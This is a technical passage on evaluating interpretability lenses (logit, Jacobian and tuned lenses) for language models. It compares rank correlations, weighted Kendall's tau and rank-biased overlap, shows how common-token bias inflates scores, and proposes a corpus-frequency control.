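Some papers divide the rank by the vocabulary size. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) does this to compare GPT-2 with Qwen3-0.6B, so that a value of 0.01 means the top 1% in both. Chance is then the same for both models, since a random ordering has a median of 0.5. But the top 1% ends at about rank 503 in GPT-2 and rank 1,519 in Qwen3, and a token at either rank is too far down the list to help someone who reads only the top ten words.

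*LayerLens* also shows why it matters which token's rank a score follows. Rathi tracks the rank of the correct next token across layers and uses the shape of this curve to predict whether the model's answer is right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the curve scores 0.815 and the model's own output probability scores 0.778. However, the curve includes the final layers, and at the last layer the correct token ranks first exactly when the model is right. The rank score therefore contains some information about the correct answer that the output probability lacks. Tracking the rank of the model's top token instead would avoid this.

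### Correlations over the whole vocabulary

All of these summaries follow one token per position. A rank correlation compares the complete orderings. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), which compares models' answer probabilities with students' choices, gives the two standard formulas:

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_v² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ = 2(n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d_v is the difference between item v's two ranks. n_c is the number of pairs of items that appear in the same order in both orderings, and n_d is the number that appear in opposite orders. Both measures are 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

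Suppose a lens copies the model's ordering but swaps places 1 and 2. Each of the two tokens moves one place, so the sum of squared differences is 1 + 1 = 2, and Spearman's ρ falls by 12/(n(n² − 1)). If the lens swaps places 40,000 and 40,001 instead, ρ falls by the same amount, although the first swap gives the wrong top token and the second would probably go unnoticed. Kendall's τ also falls equally for both swaps, because each reverses one pair.

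Swapping two adjacent ranks lowers Spearman's ρ by 0.2 for a question with four options, but by less than a trillionth for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which is too small a change to show up in 32-bit arithmetic.

Two other measures give more weight to the top. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weighted version of Kendall's τ to compare rankings of model components. If r and s are an item's ranks in the two orderings, counted from 0, a pair of items i and j gets the weight

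w_ij = 1/(r_i + 1) + 1/(r_j + 1) + 1/(s_i + 1) + 1/(s_j + 1)

The pair at places 1 and 2 has a weight of 3, and the pair at places 40,000 and 40,001 has a weight of 0.0001.

Rank-biased overlap comes from information retrieval, where researchers compare the result lists of search engines. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists that share only some of their items, and required that high ranks count more than low ones. It is a weighted average of top-k overlap over every possible k:

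RBO = (1 − a) Σ_k a^(k−1) × (top-k overlap)

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a puts more weight on the top ranks. With a = 0.9, the overlaps for k from 1 to 10 have 65% of the total weight. The next table shows how far each measure falls below 1 for three errors in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Loss from a perfect score | Places 1 and 2 swapped | Places 40,000 and 40,001 swapped | Top 100 tokens in reverse order |
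|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kendall's τ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weighted τ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0018 |
| RBO, a = 0.9 | 0.10 | practically 0 | 0.998 |

A lens that reversed the model's top hundred tokens would be useless to a reader, yet its Spearman correlation would be 0.99999998. The weighted τ ranks the three errors sensibly but still gives this lens 0.998. It sums weights over pairs of tokens, and nearly every pair includes a token from far down the list, so tokens beyond the 1,000th place still account for about a third of the total weight.

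Only rank-biased overlap gives the reversed lens a bad score, though like top-k overlap it ignores how close the swapped tokens' probabilities are.

### A constant that favours common tokens

A lens can also do well on an unweighted correlation just by putting common tokens above rare ones, because the model probably does so at most positions. The GPT-2 experimenter found that common tokens affect the median rank too. GPT-2's final normalization rescales the vector and then adds a learned constant, β. After multiplication by the unembedding matrix, each token's logit has two parts:

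logit of token v = (part that depends on the hidden state) + (W_U β)_v

The last term is the same for every prompt, at every layer and under both lenses. On a sample of 300,000 tokens, it had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Both lenses therefore move common tokens up the list before they use anything from the prompt. The experimenter subtracted the term and computed the ranks again:

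| Median rank at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small | With the constant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

Without the constant, the two lenses' ranks became about 21 and 15 times worse, so it accounts for much of how well both scored. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers, so the constant doesn't explain its lead.

The Jacobian lens's median rank in the last table entry is 40,992, far worse than the roughly 25,000 expected from a random ordering. Reversing its list would put the model's top token near rank 9,300, so the ordering at this layer isn't just noise. The lens seems to push likely tokens down systematically, perhaps because it pushes down common ones.

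However, subtracting the constant from both lenses but not from the model's own output puts the lenses at a disadvantage, because the constant helped determine the top token they have to match.

Many newer models don't have such a term. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the Jacobian lens for models with RMS normalization, which only rescales the vector:

logit of token w = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w, h_ℓ⟩ / r(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

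In this formula, u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix, Γ is a learned scaling, and r measures the size of the vector. The denominator is the same for every token, so the rank depends only on the inner product with the hidden state. Common tokens can still have an advantage in these models if the hidden states share a large average component, because that component's inner product with each token's direction is the same for every prompt.

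### The win that came from filler

The experimenter also tried keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each Jacobian and setting the rest to zero, hoping for a cleaner readout. With this change, the Jacobian lens had a better median rank than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, up from none with the full Jacobians.

In the readouts for all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them generic filler. The top five contained only tokens such as commas and spaces. The remaining 1% of the numbers belonged to two dimensions of the hidden state known for extremely large values in GPT-2. Because almost everything else was gone, the lens returned nearly the same list for every prompt.

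The experimenter rightly dismissed this win. But the logit lens had a worse median rank at seven layers than a lens that barely responds to the prompt, so its lead over the full Jacobian lens at those layers is poor evidence that it decodes the model's prediction well.

### A control that ignores the prompt

A simple control would show how high a lens can score from common tokens alone. The control is a constant lens that returns the token frequencies of a large corpus as its distribution at every position. Any real lens's score should be compared with the score of this constant lens.

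The corpus-frequency control should score fairly well under forward KL, only slightly worse than p̄, the average of the model's predictions. In the earlier example, p̄ beat a uniform lens by 3.8 nats.

For the other scores, Gupta and colleagues supply useful figures. They sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia:

| Tokens by frequency | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| 10 most common | 23–25% |
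| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

The 100 most common tokens cover less than half of the text and the 1,000 most common cover more than half, so the control's median rank for the actual next token lies between 101 and 1,000. The model's top token tends to be more common than the actual next token. In Pythia 6.9B, about a third of the final top tokens are among the ten most common. A lens that always returned whichever of these ten is most often the final top token would therefore have a top-1 agreement between about 3.3% and 33%.

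Given these figures, the Jacobian lens probably did worse than a fixed list at each of GPT-2's first seven layers, where its median rank with 150 sequences was above 1,000. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but running the control on the same 60 prompts would take minutes. A control would also help interpret the top-1 agreement of 10.7% that *JLence* reports for the Jacobian lens at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which is within the range a constant lens could reach.

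A small example shows why it is especially easy to get a good median this way. Suppose the model is certain of its next token at five positions, so that forward KL at each position is −log of the probability the lens gives that token. A content lens finds the two content words but predicts the common ones poorly.

| Model's token | Control, probability | Control, rank | Content lens, probability | Content lens, rank |
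|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0005 | 300 |
| , | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0005 | 300 |
| of | 0.03 | 3 | 0.0005 | 300 |
| tea | 0.00002 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 1 |
| spider | 0.000002 | 20,000 | 0.50 | 1 |

| Score | Control | Content lens |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank | 3 | 300 |
| Mean rank | 5,001 | 180 |
| Geometric mean rank | 57 | 31 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Top-1 agreement | 20% | 40% |
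| Forward KL (nats) | 6.73 | 4.84 |

The control has the better median rank but does worse on every other metric. Common tokens make up just over half of the positions, so the median does not reflect how badly the control does on the rest. The control's lead would disappear if "of" were replaced by a third content word that only the content lens could find, so the result can depend on which prompts a researcher chooses.

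The control also matters for interpreting the tuned lens's results on Pythia 6.9B. At the first layer, more than 75% of the lens's top guesses are among the ten most common tokens, and almost 80% of those guesses have changed by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues infer that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it processes the context. But the tuned lens adds a constant vector, which accounts for its entire lead at early layers of Sonnet 4.5, and this vector could produce the common-token guesses even if the model had made none. Gupta and colleagues say that separate experiments on the lens confirm their interpretation. Comparing the lens's guesses with and without the constant vector would be the most direct check.

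Researchers can also limit the advantage of common tokens by scoring a lens separately at positions where the model's top token is not among the 1,000 most common. By definition, the control gives these tokens ranks worse than 1,000, so a lens that ranks them near the top must have used the prompt.
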